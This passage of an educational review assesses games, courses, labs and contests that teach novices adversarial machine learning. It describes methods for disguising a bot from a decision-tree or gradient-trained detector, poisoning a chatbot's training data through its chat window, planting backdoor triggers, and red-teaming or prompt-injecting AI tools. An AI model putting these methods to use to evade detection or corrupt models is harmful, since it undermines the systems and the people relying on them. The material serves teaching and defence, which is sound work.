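Players also attack by drawing in iNNk, a web game in which people play against a neural network (Villareale, Acosta-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020). One player, the Sketcher, draws a secret word, and a teammate tries to guess it before the network does. Each round lasts 30 seconds. The network learned from 50 million sketches of 345 words, collected by Google's drawing game Quick, Draw!, and it can guess only those words. The screen shows its current guess and confidence. Wrong guesses by either side help the network, because the software removes those words from its options.

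Unlike Breakable Machine, this game requires a teammate to recognise the word, so a meaningless scribble may fool the network but won't win the round. This keeps an important part of the idea of an adversarial example, which is that people still understand the input while the model gets it wrong. As in spoofing, though, the changes are visible and nobody calculates them.

In early tests, players found several ways to win. One player given the word "eyeglasses" drew an eye and then a pair of drinking glasses. Another drew "mouse" as a computer mouse. The most common trick was to add crosshatching or unrelated shapes, so the designers set a separate ink limit for each word.

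The designers later tried to counter such tricks by combining several models, as described in *Dealing with Adversarial Player Strategies in the Neural Network Game iNNk* (2021). They had observed about eight people playing four games each. Dotted outlines were easy to imitate for training by repeatedly releasing the mouse while drawing. Picture puzzles such as the eye and glasses were harder, since a word like "dog" doesn't split into parts. A class could compare this difficulty with the limits of adversarial training.

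The best evidence about players comes from *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is* (Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu, 2022), a study of 20 adult students, with an average age of 22.8, who played in ten pairs. Eighteen reported little knowledge of AI and two reported none, so they were much closer to non-specialists than the people who tested AdvEx. The pairs played 247 rounds in total. They talked aloud as they played, and after each of three matches they explained how they thought the network worked. The researchers then asked them to stop using any strategy they believed was effective, so they would keep exploring.

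Learners who fooled the network didn't always work out what it had learned from. One pair won several rounds with simple drawings and concluded that the network had learned from photorealistic images, when it had learned from sketches. Two other pairs correctly decided, each after losing a round, that it had learned from human drawings.

Pairs also drew different conclusions from the success of upside-down drawings. One pair won repeatedly with them and concluded that the network recognised only upright drawings. Another pair also won this way, but after losing once they decided that the network had learned their strategy. By the end, they compared it to a chess program that learns an opponent's moves. But the designers had trained the network beforehand, and the only adjustment they describe during play is the removal of wrong guesses.

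Villareale and colleagues did not score the accuracy of the players' beliefs, so they could not determine how common such errors were. The interviews may also have made the players think harder than they would in an ordinary game. Even so, some players did not notice the confidence percentage until the later matches, which shows that displaying a number does not guarantee that learners will use it.

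Playing more rounds may not correct these beliefs. Villareale and colleagues cite research by Gero and colleagues on a cooperative word-guessing game, in which people who played more did not understand the AI better. People who won more often did understand it better, but that understanding may have been why they won. Villareale and colleagues also cite a study of a music recommender in which a 15-minute tutorial made users' beliefs about the system more accurate. After a game, a teacher could therefore have pupils write down how they think the model works and then show them some of its training data. A few sketches from Quick, Draw! would have been enough to correct the pair who thought the network had learned from photorealistic images.

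## Curricula and labs tried with teachers and students

Players of Breakable Machine and iNNk attack a classifier that someone else trained, and a round lasts seconds or minutes. A longer course gives students time to build a classifier before they try to fool it, which might prevent some of the wrong beliefs that iNNk's players formed. Researchers in the United States have designed several such courses since 2021. Most of the evidence about them is teachers' and students' opinions, and no study seems to have tested what learners learned about attacks.

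### Sorting accounts, then disguising a bot

*Beyond Black-Boxes* (Broll and Grover, 2023) describes AI and Cybersecurity for Teens, a free high school course. Pupils program in NetsBlox, a language where they snap blocks together instead of typing code. Broll and Grover were inspired by Bruner's claim about honest simplification, and wanted pupils to see how a model learns instead of only playing with a finished one.

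The lesson plans on the course website, AI & Cybersecurity for Teens, fill 20 class periods of about 45 minutes. The early periods cover ciphers, a chat program and ways of flooding it with messages. Adversarial examples come in periods 17 and 18. A teacher who wanted to teach only adversarial examples would still need the five earlier periods on machine learning, and probably the two that introduce NetsBlox.

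The first model pupils train is a decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no questions. They receive invented data about Twitter accounts, each labelled as a bot or a human, and look for features that separate the two groups. They write their own if-then rules and then work out how a program could choose the rules automatically. To keep the programming manageable, the course first explains the method in plain steps, then gives pupils scrambled blocks to arrange. A teacher can also hand out the finished code.

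Once the tree works, the teacher asks pupils to invent an account that it labels "not bot", and then to change an existing bot until the tree mislabels it. Suppose the tree first checks whether an account posts more than 50 times a day, and labels it "bot" if so. Otherwise, it checks whether the account follows more than 20 people for each follower it has, and labels it "bot" if so and "not bot" if not. A bot that posts 60 times a day and follows 30 people per follower has to drop to 50 posts and 20 people to be labeled "not bot", because cutting its posts alone only moves it to the second check.

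Pupils can work out how to disguise a bot account from a decision tree by tracing its branches. For this reason, the project team recommended starting with readable models such as trees in a 2021 post for Communications of the ACM. Attacks on neural networks usually depend on gradients, which require calculus that the intended pupils, aged 13 to 15, have not learned. The tree exercise also keeps an essential feature of evasion, since the disguised account is still a bot and the model has not changed.

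But a tree is a poor guide to how a neural network fails. Going from 60 posts a day to 51 doesn't change the tree's answer, while going from 51 to 50 can reverse it. The loss is flat on either side of that threshold, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method would leave the account unchanged. Pupils who had attacked only trees would probably expect an attacker to make obvious changes to one or two weak features, instead of adding up thousands of tiny changes. They might also expect the developer to repair the model by moving a threshold, which is not an option in a network with millions of weights.

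The printed tree also gives pupils white-box access that the owner of a real bot would rarely have. To have pupils try a simple black-box attack, a teacher could hide the tree, let them submit accounts, and tell them only the labels. If the account's other features look human, pupils can find a threshold between 1 and 100 posts in seven tries by halving the range each time.

### From a hidden curve to a poisoned detector

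The course introduces gradients through a game in which pupils look for the lowest point of a hidden curve. Each click reveals the curve's height at that position, with an arrow that shows the slope and points downhill. Pupils can then write a program to do the same search, using a method called gradient descent.

For the curve (x − 3)², the slope at x is 2(x − 3). A program that starts at 0 and moves downhill by a tenth of the slope each time goes to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.46, and approaches 3. If it moves by the full slope, it alternates between 6 and 0 forever. Pupils can discover this by experiment without knowing how to calculate the slope, because the arrow shows it to them.

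The class collects mouse movements from people and bots registering on a mock website. Each recording becomes a few numbers, such as the length of the mouse's path and its average speed. In a later activity, the class uses gradient descent to train a detector. The detector gives each number a weight, which the course calls an "importance number", and combines them into a prediction.

To fool the detector, pupils keep the weights fixed and apply the same search to the input, changing a bot's numbers in the direction that makes them look more human. They also attack images with adversarial.js. The order of these lessons is sensible because pupils learn that an attacker can use the method just after they have used it for training. However, a detector with two inputs can't show an imperceptible attack, and neither can a flat drawing of a boundary. To disguise the bot, pupils also have to reprogram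 it to move the mouse in a way that produces the new numbers.

Broll and Grover also suggest a poisoning exercise in which pupils produce human data that resemble their bot's. Pupils could register by hand while moving the mouse as the bot does, then train the detector on these recordings. The detector may learn to treat such movements as human and let the bot through. Every label is correct, as in a clean-label attack, because a person made the movements.

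### What the teachers thought

*Cybersecurity Education in the Age of AI* (Grover, Broll and Babb, 2023) reports on two online workshops with twelve high-school teachers, nearly all of whom taught cybersecurity. In the first, in autumn 2021, seven teachers spent 15 hours on the activities, and six completed surveys before and after. Their average comfort with AI topics rose from 2.7 to 3.7, on a scale from 1 (the topics were totally new to them) to 5 (they considered themselves experts). They rated the course 4.5 out of 5 for innovativeness and 4.3 for how well it combined AI with cybersecurity.

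The second workshop took place over a week in summer 2022. Participants had to agree to use the activities in their classes and share what happened, which made recruitment difficult, and only five of the seven recruits took part. All five gave the course the highest possible rating for combining the two subjects. Their median rating of how likely they were to teach the material in the coming year was 97 out of 100, which is unsurprising because they had already agreed to teach it.

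For individual activities, the teachers' median likelihood was 100 for ciphers, the chat program and a discussion of deepfakes, 98 for writing a registration bot, and 80 for the decision tree. The lowest medians were 70, for training the detector with gradient descent and for generating an adversarial example. Five teachers are too few for the exact order to mean much, but they seem to have been least certain about the lessons that explain how evasion works.

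Some teachers said that gradient descent and models that generate fakes were "too much in the weeds of AI" and did not see their relevance to an introductory cybersecurity course. Teachers had some concern about preparation time, which they rated 3.4 out of 5. Many cybersecurity teachers use ready-made courses, and adding new activities to them takes work. The five teachers rated themselves only 3.6 on understanding how the techniques work well enough to teach them. They also asked for separate practice with lists that contain other lists, the only programming idea in the course beyond an introductory level.

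These are teachers' opinions, and neither workshop measured what students learn. Grover and colleagues report that one teacher used a few of the activities in autumn 2022. A preliminary analysis of data from nine students found that they enjoyed the activities, especially the chat program and its extensions, and were eager to learn more. Grover and colleagues do not say whether these students attacked a model, and no fuller classroom study seems to have followed.

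Other American projects have published even less about their learners. Northern Illinois University's *Secure-AI Project* (2026) describes a six-module course whose fifth module covers adversarial attacks. One Illinois high school piloted the course in spring 2026, but the project has not released results. *Integrity, Confidentiality, and Equity* presents labs in which students manipulate models with adversarial examples and then try defences, and it discusses teaching methods and technical requirements.

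### A lab with the code hidden

AI and Cybersecurity for Teens has pupils write code, whereas ADVANCE Labs' *Adversarial Attack on Cyberbully Detection Models Lab*, funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets students outside computing attack a neural network without coding. Their task is to make an image classifier label unsafe pictures as safe. The lab's title is somewhat misleading because the classifier learned from drawings, neutral pictures and three categories of sexual image, so it detects sexual content, which may or may not involve bullying. A school would need a different classifier and different pictures.

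The ADVANCE Labs manual for computing students has the same title and uses the same classifier, so a comparison shows what the designers removed.

| Feature | Students outside computing | Computing students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 2 | 8 |
| Work with code | Press a play button and choose ε from a menu | Fill in missing code, including the attack formulas |
| Formula for the attack | x′ = x + δ | x′ = x + δ, where δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ) |
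| Attacks | One-step | One-step, and one that repeats many small steps |
| Description of ε | A "control value" | Sets the size of the change, and larger values are easier to see |
| Discussion | How the attack works, problems it could cause, and which ε to choose | Observations about the two attacks |

Students outside computing can still observe the main result, how accuracy changes with ε. But the formula x′ = x + δ shows only that the altered picture is the original plus something, which is equally true of random speckle. Students then have to explain how the attack works, but the manual gives them little to say except that the attack finds a harmful δ. They also have to choose the best ε, although the manual doesn't mention that larger values make the alteration easier to see. The sample pictures in the lab may make this clear. A session with the grey cards beforehand would supply the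 missing idea about direction without adding code.

Leaving out the multi-step attack can make models look more resistant than they are. In *AI Security Literacy*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 three times and averaged the results. Accuracy was 79.3% on unaltered images. At ε = 2/255, it fell to 19.7% under a one-step attack and 8.1% under a ten-step attack.

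The manual also contains two mistakes that beginners would struggle to spot. It defines a targeted attack as one that stops the model from predicting a specific label, but the term normally means an attack that makes the model give a label the attacker has chosen. The second task, in which students run the attack, is titled "Cyberbullying detection without an attack".

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of this lab. The closest evidence concerns an earlier lab in the series, in which students train a model to detect abusive text but do not attack it. *AI-Cybersecurity Education Through Designing AI-based Cyberharassment Detection Lab* (Okpala, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of that earlier lab in a social statistics course at North Carolina A&T State University in spring and autumn 2022. Students rated their own knowledge of how machine learning works from 1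 (proficient) to 5 (none).

The spring class worked with visible Python code and found it frustrating. Students' average rating of their own knowledge barely improved, from 4.10 to 3.89 (lower is better). For the autumn class, Okpala and colleagues hid the code, wrote simpler and more detailed instructions, and gave a lecture first. The average improved from 4.43 to 3.13. Some of the 21 autumn students skipped the second survey, but even if everyone who skipped it had rated their knowledge as "none", the average would still have improved to about 3.7.

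Okpala and colleagues credit the lecture in particular, but they made several changes at once, so the comparison cannot show how much hiding the code helped. The ratings are also self-assessments, and a student who has pressed a play button and watched a graph appear may feel more knowledgeable without being able to explain the graph.

In *Enhancing AI-Centered Social Cybersecurity Education through Learning Platform Design*, Vishwamitra, Okpala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 201 students at two universities about two labs on detecting bullying. Only 25 of the students were from outside computing, and these came from the same statistics course in the same two semesters. The paper also describes the attack lab, but the researchers did not evaluate it.

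### Activities without computers

A class can learn about training and testing without any software. Bachelor, Furman and Favaloro (2026), in *GIFTS*, describe "Becoming an ML Model", a 45-minute activity from an introductory course at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Students see a picture, agree in small groups on a number for it, and then learn the correct number. Nobody tells them that the number is the object's worth on a scale from 1 to 10. A picture of seven bananas has the number 1, which helps students rule out counting the objects.

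After 13 pictures of this kind, the class guesses numbers for six more before seeing any answers, which measures the class's accuracy. The last five pictures have no answers, like the new material that a model receives after training. The share of students who correctly identified and ordered the steps of training, testing and use rose from 36% before the activity to 95% afterwards. Bachelor and colleagues do not report how many students answered, and they had no comparison group. The activity ends with slides that explain these steps, so students may simply have remembered the slides.

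The activity includes no attack, but one of its effects resembles poisoning. Students often changed a guess to fit the earlier numbers, even when they thought the new guess was less realistic. A teacher could use this tendency to act out a backdoor. Four training pictures would have a red dot and the number 10, whatever they showed. The six test pictures would have no dots, so the class would measure its accuracy as usual and find nothing wrong. In the final stage, the teacher would show a cheap pencil with a red dot. Students might notice the dots early and become suspicious, so the idea needs testing.

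Role-play about AI security can leave out attacks on models. AI for Good's *Secure and trustworthy AI* (2026) announced a 90-minute workshop in July 2026 for 20 beginners aged 14 and over, with challenge cards and teams of attackers and defenders. The risks it named included phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, which deceive people, sometimes with the help of AI, rather than attack models.

### Attacks in school AI frameworks

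Teachers are more likely to find time to teach attacks on models if official frameworks include them. Yocam and colleagues reviewed work on AI literacy in schools, including the US guidelines known as AI4K12 and UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for students. They concluded that this work covers security at most under ethics or societal impact, and never as a subject in which pupils progress from one level to the next. They sell a platform for teaching AI security, so they have an interest in finding a gap. Their review leaves out the AI literacy framework from the OECD and the European Commission, so it doesn't show whether that framework includes attacks on models.

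The US Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) released new standards in July 2026. CSTA's *AI in the Foundational Standards* (2026) marks which of them are relevant to AI, and several of these concern design, ethics and bias. For example, high-school students should evaluate the ethical implications, societal impacts and potential biases of algorithms. A teacher could meet this standard without mentioning attacks, but a lesson on who can make an algorithm fail, and who is harmed when it does, would also fit.

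CSTA also publishes more advanced standards for high-school specialities, including separate sets for AI and cybersecurity, according to the San Diego County Office of Education's *CSTA Computer Science Standards 2026 Released at July National Conference*. Attacks on models belong to both subjects, so a school that teaches AI and cybersecurity in separate courses would have to decide which course covers the attacks.

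Yocam and colleagues propose their own framework, which names attacks directly. A novice knows that a small change to an input can break a model. An apprentice can carry out an attack and apply a defence. A practitioner can test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it, and report which attack produced the result. Their platform, NeuralFortify, turns these skills into a browser game for grades 6 to 8, in which pupils fool an image classifier, copy it by sending it queries, and then defend it. They have not validated the framework or collected any data from learners. The practitioner level looks ambitious for pupils of about 11 to 14, since even researchers have published defences that later failed against adaptive attacks.

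## Contests and surveys on poisoning and defence

Students of computer security often practise in capture-the-flag contests, in which solving a challenge reveals a hidden code, the flag. Contest records show who succeeded, whereas the school courses have not published such results for their lessons on attacks. But a player can reach a flag by trial and error, and the researchers who have run contests on attacking models used questionnaires rather than tests to assess what players had learned.

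### Two challenges set in a bakery

Kakkad and colleagues designed two challenges for picoCTF, a contest website hosted by Carnegie Mellon University, and tried them on 15 of the university's students. They advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts" (CTF stands for capture the flag). Ten specialised in information security and two in AI, and 14 had used a contest website before. The students had 15 minutes for each challenge.

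In the first challenge, the player trains LollyAI, a program that matches sentences to six bakery products. It starts with no training data. Each time the player types a sentence, LollyAI adds it to the training data, retrains, and shows its new confidence on six test sentences. The flag appears when confidence has passed 80% on all six. The program rejects repeated sentences, copies of the test sentences and very short entries.

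In the second challenge, the player is a bakery employee whom a rival bakery has bribed. The employer's website has a chatbot that takes orders and learns from what customers type. The player must corrupt its training data so that it mistakes the best-selling cookie for something else. The player is a white-box attacker because the employee built the chatbot. Kakkad and colleagues had clean-label methods in mind, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels.

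Twelve of the 15 students solved the first challenge, and none solved the second. Eight still said that 15 minutes had been enough for the second, perhaps because they ran out of ideas before the time was up. The others suggested about 30 minutes on average. Students found the second challenge harder in every respect they rated, including the wording of the task and working out an approach, so the ratings don't isolate a single cause.

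A solve rate of zero also does not show how close anyone came. A student who made the chatbot confuse the wrong product would be counted as failing, as would one who never realised that the chatbot learned from messages.

Kakkad and colleagues asked students for their opinions before and after the challenges. Afterwards, more students agreed that contests are a good way to learn about machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. They were slightly less positive about contests as a way to learn security. They called the challenges "fun", but nobody had finished the second one, so their enjoyment doesn't show that they could poison a model. The questionnaire asked whether the challenges had improved their knowledge of adversarial machine learning, but the paper doesn't report the answers, and nobody tested that knowledge.

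Nine of the 15 students favoured contests as a way to learn. Two did not, and one was the only psychology student, probably the closest to a non-specialist. One person's opinion proves little, but researchers who advertise for enthusiasts will seldom hear from people who dislike contests.

### A step between the two challenges

The first challenge gives feedback on every added sentence, so players can see that the model depends on its training data. But it contains no attack, and it is flawed even as a lesson about training because players can see all six test sentences and win by paraphrasing them. LollyAI would then be confident about those six sentences but might still fail on what a real customer types.

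In the second challenge, the player has to mount an attack straight away. They must work out which sentences would make the chatbot misread orders for the cookie, then get them into the training data through the chat. In the mouse-movement exercise suggested for AI and Cybersecurity for Teens, by contrast, pupils know from the start what kind of data to add.

Kakkad and colleagues classed the first challenge as "beginner" and the second as "advanced". Their study had no intermediate level, and they recommend that future contests add one with simple versions of poisoning and label flipping, as well as pop-up hints for newcomers.

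An intermediate challenge could keep the screen from the first and introduce a single wrong label. A toy program might look only for "Bobby", the name of the cookie. Its confidence in "cookie" is the share of training sentences containing "Bobby" that are labelled "cookie". Four correctly labelled sentences give 100%. Adding one sentence about Bobby wrongly labelled "cake" lowers this to 80%, and adding four lowers it to 50%. A fifth lowers it to 44%, and the program answers "cake".

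The player would see the effect of each added sentence, as in the first challenge. The program's answers about the other five products would stay the same, as in other targeted attacks. Like the nearest-average classifier, though, the toy program would give a false idea of how much poison a large model needs.

Before adding each sentence, the player could predict the new percentage. At the end, the program could list its training sentences so that the player could look for the wrong labels, which would introduce a defence. Only a trial could show whether players who had done this would do better with the chatbot.

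### A guided poisoning lesson

CHEESEHub's online lesson *SVM Poisoning Attack* leads students through an attack. It allows 10 minutes for teaching and 30 for exercises. Students open a notebook, a web page that combines instructions with Python code, and fill in missing lines in five parts. They create poisoned examples for a support vector machine that recognises handwritten digits, much as Biggio and colleagues did. They then measure its test accuracy with and without the poison, and try one defence.

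Students learn more about an attack from comparing two accuracy figures than from a flag, because they can see how much damage the poison caused. But students who have done only this exercise may expect the same comparison to reveal a targeted attack like the one in the bakery.

The lesson is also unsuitable for most non-specialists in its present form, since it requires Python and a gradient-based method. CHEESEHub labels it "pre-alpha", meaning its designers are still putting it together, and gives no results from learners.

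### Maestro and its leaderboard

*Maestro* (Geleta, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform on which a much larger group of students competed. The University of California, Irvine, used it in an undergraduate AI course with 70 students in winter 2022 and 77 that spring. Students wrote programs to attack image classifiers and then programs to defend them. In a final "war" phase, they tested their programs against the best ones from the earlier phases. The platform covers evasion but not poisoning.

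The server runs each program against models that students cannot see. For an attack, it measures how far accuracy falls, how much the images change, how many queries the attack makes and how long it takes. For a defence, it measures accuracy under attack and the extra time needed to prepare the model. A formula combines these measurements into an overall score.

The hidden models prevent students from tailoring their work to a visible test, as LollyAI's players could. But students may submit as many programs as they like before the deadline, so someone could make random adjustments and keep whichever version scored best. The overall score also depends on the teacher's priorities. Suppose one attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 20% but leaves obvious marks, while another cuts it to 40% with changes that nobody notices. The first will rank higher if the formula gives more weight to damage, and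 the second if it gives more weight to stealth, but neither rank shows whether the student can explain the attack.

At the end of the course, students rated statements such as "I was able to understand class material because I could practice in Maestro." The median answer to most questions was "agree". Geleta and colleagues concluded that the leaderboard had contributed effectively to learning. Their one-page summary, *Design Factors of Maestro* (Geleta, Xu and colleagues, 2023), goes further, calling the leaderboard "crucial for effective student learning".

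The survey can't support either conclusion, because it measured only what students believed they had learned. Geleta and colleagues report no test scores or grades. Only the spring class had the leaderboard, but they combined both classes' answers, including those to a question about whether leaderboards had made students work harder. They could have compared the two classes' work on the same assignments, which would have been better evidence than the students' opinions even if the classes differed in other ways.

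Students who felt they had gained skills also tended to rate Maestro highly. This may mean that the platform taught them well, or only that some students rated everything highly. AdvEx's quiz had problems too, but its questions at least had right and wrong answers.

Students most liked being able to sort the leaderboard and look back at their own earlier submissions. The history helps them learn because they can check whether a change helped, which they can't do from a rank alone. For beginners, a teacher could require a one-sentence explanation next to each score, much as Hilke and colleagues display the winning pictures. Other pupils could then test whether the explanation was right.

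Scores for defences need particular care because they hold only for the attacks tried. In the browser game NeuralFortify, pupils who have defended a classifier face a second attack adapted to their defence, so they can see whether the protection was real. While building the game, Yocam and colleagues decided that a robustness score was not enough without the attack and evaluation method used to obtain it. A classroom leaderboard could show these in an extra column.

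### What professionals understand

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a Carnegie Mellon alumni network. Nine had experience in security and ten in machine learning. Five had come across a security problem in a machine-learning project. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described how someone might attack one, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering. Seven of the 12 kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media, and none mentioned contests as a source.

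The survey doesn't support the paper's main finding from it, that people with a background in security are more concerned about attacks on models. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which adds up the probabilities of all possible results at least as unlikely as the one observed, but they reported only the probability of the observed result and made some arithmetic errors. The correct values are about 0.80 for experience in security (reported as 0.017), 0.07 for education in security (reported as 0.035) and 0.73 for education in privacy (reported as 0.001). None is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

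The question also seems to have been about how relevant security is to machine learning, not how concerned people were. One of the seven people with an education in security chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. With 12 people, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't show that education in security raises concern.

Some of the professionals recommended encrypting data or following basic security practices. These measures are sensible but would not stop the bakery attack, in which the harmful examples arrive through the chat window like any customer's message.

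In interviews, some practitioners similarly confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies and had them draw their systems. One participant started with evasion but ended up talking about which keys the company used. Another took a backdoor to mean malicious code in a Python module. A third thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the attacker could have used data that customers upload.

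These answers are partly right, since an attacker does need some way to reach a model, and passwords and keys can block some routes. The mistake is to assume that the attacker has to break in, when many systems accept inputs from anyone. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "backdoor" caused the misunderstanding about Python, because in ordinary security the word means a hidden way into software. A teacher can avoid this by saying that the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger.

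The participants had good general knowledge of machine learning, answering an average of 6.64 out of 8 questions correctly, where guessing would give 2.66. Only one person claimed to be "familiar" with any attack, but the questionnaire defined "familiar" as being able to write down the mathematics. Most had at least heard of the common attacks.

People's descriptions of their own knowledge were also a poor guide to what they understood. One person who reported attending lectures on attacks seemed to think that poisoning applied specifically to neural networks. Another, who reported no training in security or attacks, correctly explained that someone could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and training a new model on its answers. These are only two cases, but they are a reason for caution about ratings like those from Maestro's students.

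*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes research by Boenisch and colleagues in which nearly two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about. Concern and knowledge may still be connected. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived the threats.

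### Misconceptions that begin with the definition

The most useful interviews for teachers come from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 people who worked with machine learning, most of them recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place. Several had assumed that security had nothing to do with their work.

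Three participants had learned about these attacks at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a specific way to protect the data or the model. Others had learned about them from podcasts and blogs, which tended to cover attacks but not defences. A contest that ends when the model fails could also leave entrants without any knowledge of how to defend it.

Some people who knew about the attacks misjudged the access an attacker needs. One participant's company let customers use its models over the internet, so an attacker could have searched for adversarial examples by sending inputs and reading the answers. He believed that adversarial examples were possible only if someone got deep inside the company's own systems. Another trusted the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, which would not help if the attacker was a legitimate customer.

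Towards the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues defined adversarial machine learning and gave several examples. Some participants formed these same misconceptions while listening, and only a detailed discussion cleared them up. If a definition with examples can mislead people who build models for a living, a teacher should not rely on one for beginners. It is safer to have pupils explain the attack in their own words and say what the attacker would need.

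No participant in these contests, surveys and interviews is known to have been a non-specialist. Interviews with 15 or 21 people can uncover a misconception but not measure how common it is. Pupils may have different misconceptions. They are unlikely to mention cryptographic keys, but many probably associate hacking with stolen passwords, so they might also assume that an attacker has to break in.

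Teachers could check this with a short question, which would also work as a test after a contest. "A website sorts photographs and lets anyone upload pictures. A stranger has no password and cannot break into the website's computers. Which attacks could the stranger still carry out, and why?"

- Alter a photograph so that the website gives it the wrong label.
- Make the website learn a wrong label.
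- Change the numbers inside the model directly.

The first is possible, and so is the second if the website trains on what people upload and the stranger can influence the labels or the pictures. The third requires breaking in. Pupils who reject all three believe, like some of the professionals, that every attack begins with a break-in, while those who accept all three have not understood the difference between using a model and controlling it. A player could have earned LollyAI's flag with either misunderstanding.

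## Whether novices should learn by attacking

Most of the games, labs and contests described so far have learners attack a model themselves. Their designers assume that attacking teaches something that watching a demonstration or building a defence would not. The case for this approach rests on a few observations, some teachers' reflections and an argument about what citizens need to know. Objections come partly from computer-security courses, whose teachers have for years recorded what students do with attack skills after class.

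### A robot that counted legs

*F\*ck Around and Find Out* (O'Neill, 2025) gives the fullest account of someone learning this way. In 2022, O'Neill rebuilt part of an older experiment in which people teach a robot to sort animals. In each round, the person and the robot see three animals. The person silently picks one and enters its category, such as "mammal", from a list of seven. The robot guesses which animal the person picked, then adjusts the links between that category and the animal's features.

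In one round the animals were a pike, a lynx and an earthworm, and Participant 5 pressed "insect" by mistake. When the robot guessed the lynx, he wondered aloud, "why would it think a puma is an insect?" He then began entering false labels on purpose, choosing ones that fitted none of the three animals and trying to predict how the robot would go wrong. Eventually he decided that there was "something going on" with the number of legs.

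He was right. O'Neill's team had tried to copy the original robot's learning method, in which every feature counted in proportion, but their version mistakenly gave the number of legs far too much influence. The first wrong guess also fits this explanation, since the lynx was the only one of the three animals with legs.

The false labels were a form of data poisoning, because the robot learned from each round. An ordinary poisoner wants the model to fail later, unnoticed, but Participant 5 wanted to see the failure immediately so that he could compare it with his prediction and work out the robot's rule. He would have learned less from correct labels. A robot that picks the lynx for "mammal" could be relying on any feature that lynxes share with other mammals, but when no animal fits the label, its guess shows which features count most. But each false label also changed the robot, so his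 earlier tests altered the model he used in later ones. A teacher who repeated the exercise could avoid this by restoring the same trained model after each test.

The robot's score could not measure what Participant 5 had learned, because it counted the robot's correct guesses. In a round with a false label, no guess could be correct, so his experiments could only lower the score. Someone who followed the instructions could have raised it without noticing the legs. To measure his learning, O'Neill would have had to ask him to predict the robot's guesses about new animals.

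O'Neill calls the observation "anecdotal", and it proves very little. It concerns one man, whose background O'Neill doesn't give, and nobody planned it or tested him afterwards. The robot also had a large, simple flaw. If the copy had worked properly, the same strategy might not have revealed anything so clear. Players of iNNk experimented on a neural network in a similar way, and some formed false beliefs about it. O'Neill also doesn't report what the other participants worked out by teaching the robot properly. The case shows that sabotage, like the failures before instruction described earlier, can lead a person to a correct idea about a model, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

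### Attack as a civic skill

Walton and Bae (2025) argue in *The Right to Red-Team*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that schools should teach pupils to attack AI systems responsibly to find their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They consider this a civic skill because people increasingly live with language models and AI agents. Citizens, they argue, must be able to probe these systems, recognise when one is manipulating them, and hold the systems to account. They think lessons that only describe AI do not prepare pupils for this.

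It is easy to agree that citizens should be able to question AI systems, but whether attacking these systems teaches them to do so needs to be tested. People judge whether food is safe without testing it themselves, by relying on inspectors and knowing roughly what an inspection involves. Pupils might similarly learn to read the results of other people's tests of AI systems.

Holding a public service accountable also takes more than finding one photograph that its classifier mislabels. To show that the service is unreliable or unfair, somebody has to count how often such errors happen and whom they affect. A civic lesson in attacking would therefore need to teach pupils to record their failed attempts too, which a leaderboard of best scores does not encourage.

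Some schools already have pupils attack AI tools to learn about security. In *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom*, Heverin studied 12 girls in a cybersecurity and ethical hacking class at an American school as they tested AI tools from an attacker's point of view. The project looked at self-efficacy, the girls' belief that they could handle AI security. This was a sensible focus because Heverin had found that girls often lack confidence in this area. But pupils can gain confidence without gaining skill, and girls who choose a hacking class are not typical beginners.

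### What teachers wrote after attacking AI

*Pedagogical Unforgetting Through Red-Teaming*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, studied teachers instead of pupils. Twenty-five educators tried to provoke AI systems into producing harmful output and then wrote reflections. The paper sorts their responses into three groups. "Guardians" developed safety rules, "Transformers" redesigned their lessons to expose the limits of AI, and "Resistors" kept parts of their teaching free of AI.

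Written reflections are a good way to find out how teachers interpret an experience. The three groups show that the same exercise can lead people to quite different conclusions. Planners of such a workshop can expect some participants to leave wanting less AI in school, which may be a reasoned decision or an overreaction.

Reflections are much weaker evidence of change. The study concludes that the exercise moved teachers from passive trust to active critique, but a text written afterwards is a poor record of how much they trusted AI before. People who have just spent a session making AI misbehave also know what kind of reflection the organisers hope to read. The study reports that all 25 teachers reconnected with educational values that enthusiasm for technology had obscured, but such a uniform result may reflect how the researchers read the texts more than how the teachers changed. To find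 out whether the Transformers changed their lessons, someone would have to visit their classrooms.

### Attacking compared with defending

Computer-security teachers have argued about attack exercises for much longer, and at least one study has compared them with a defensive approach. For his doctoral thesis, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009), Martin Mink designed two introductory courses for university students, one built around attacks and the other around protection. Results from tests of security knowledge and awareness and a practical final exam tended to favour the attack course. Mink concluded that the difference was not significant enough for a firm answer, which would require more data.

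The result was later cited with less caution. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) still described it only as a "tendency". *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014) cited their work as suggesting that attacking had led to better understanding, without mentioning the doubt about significance.

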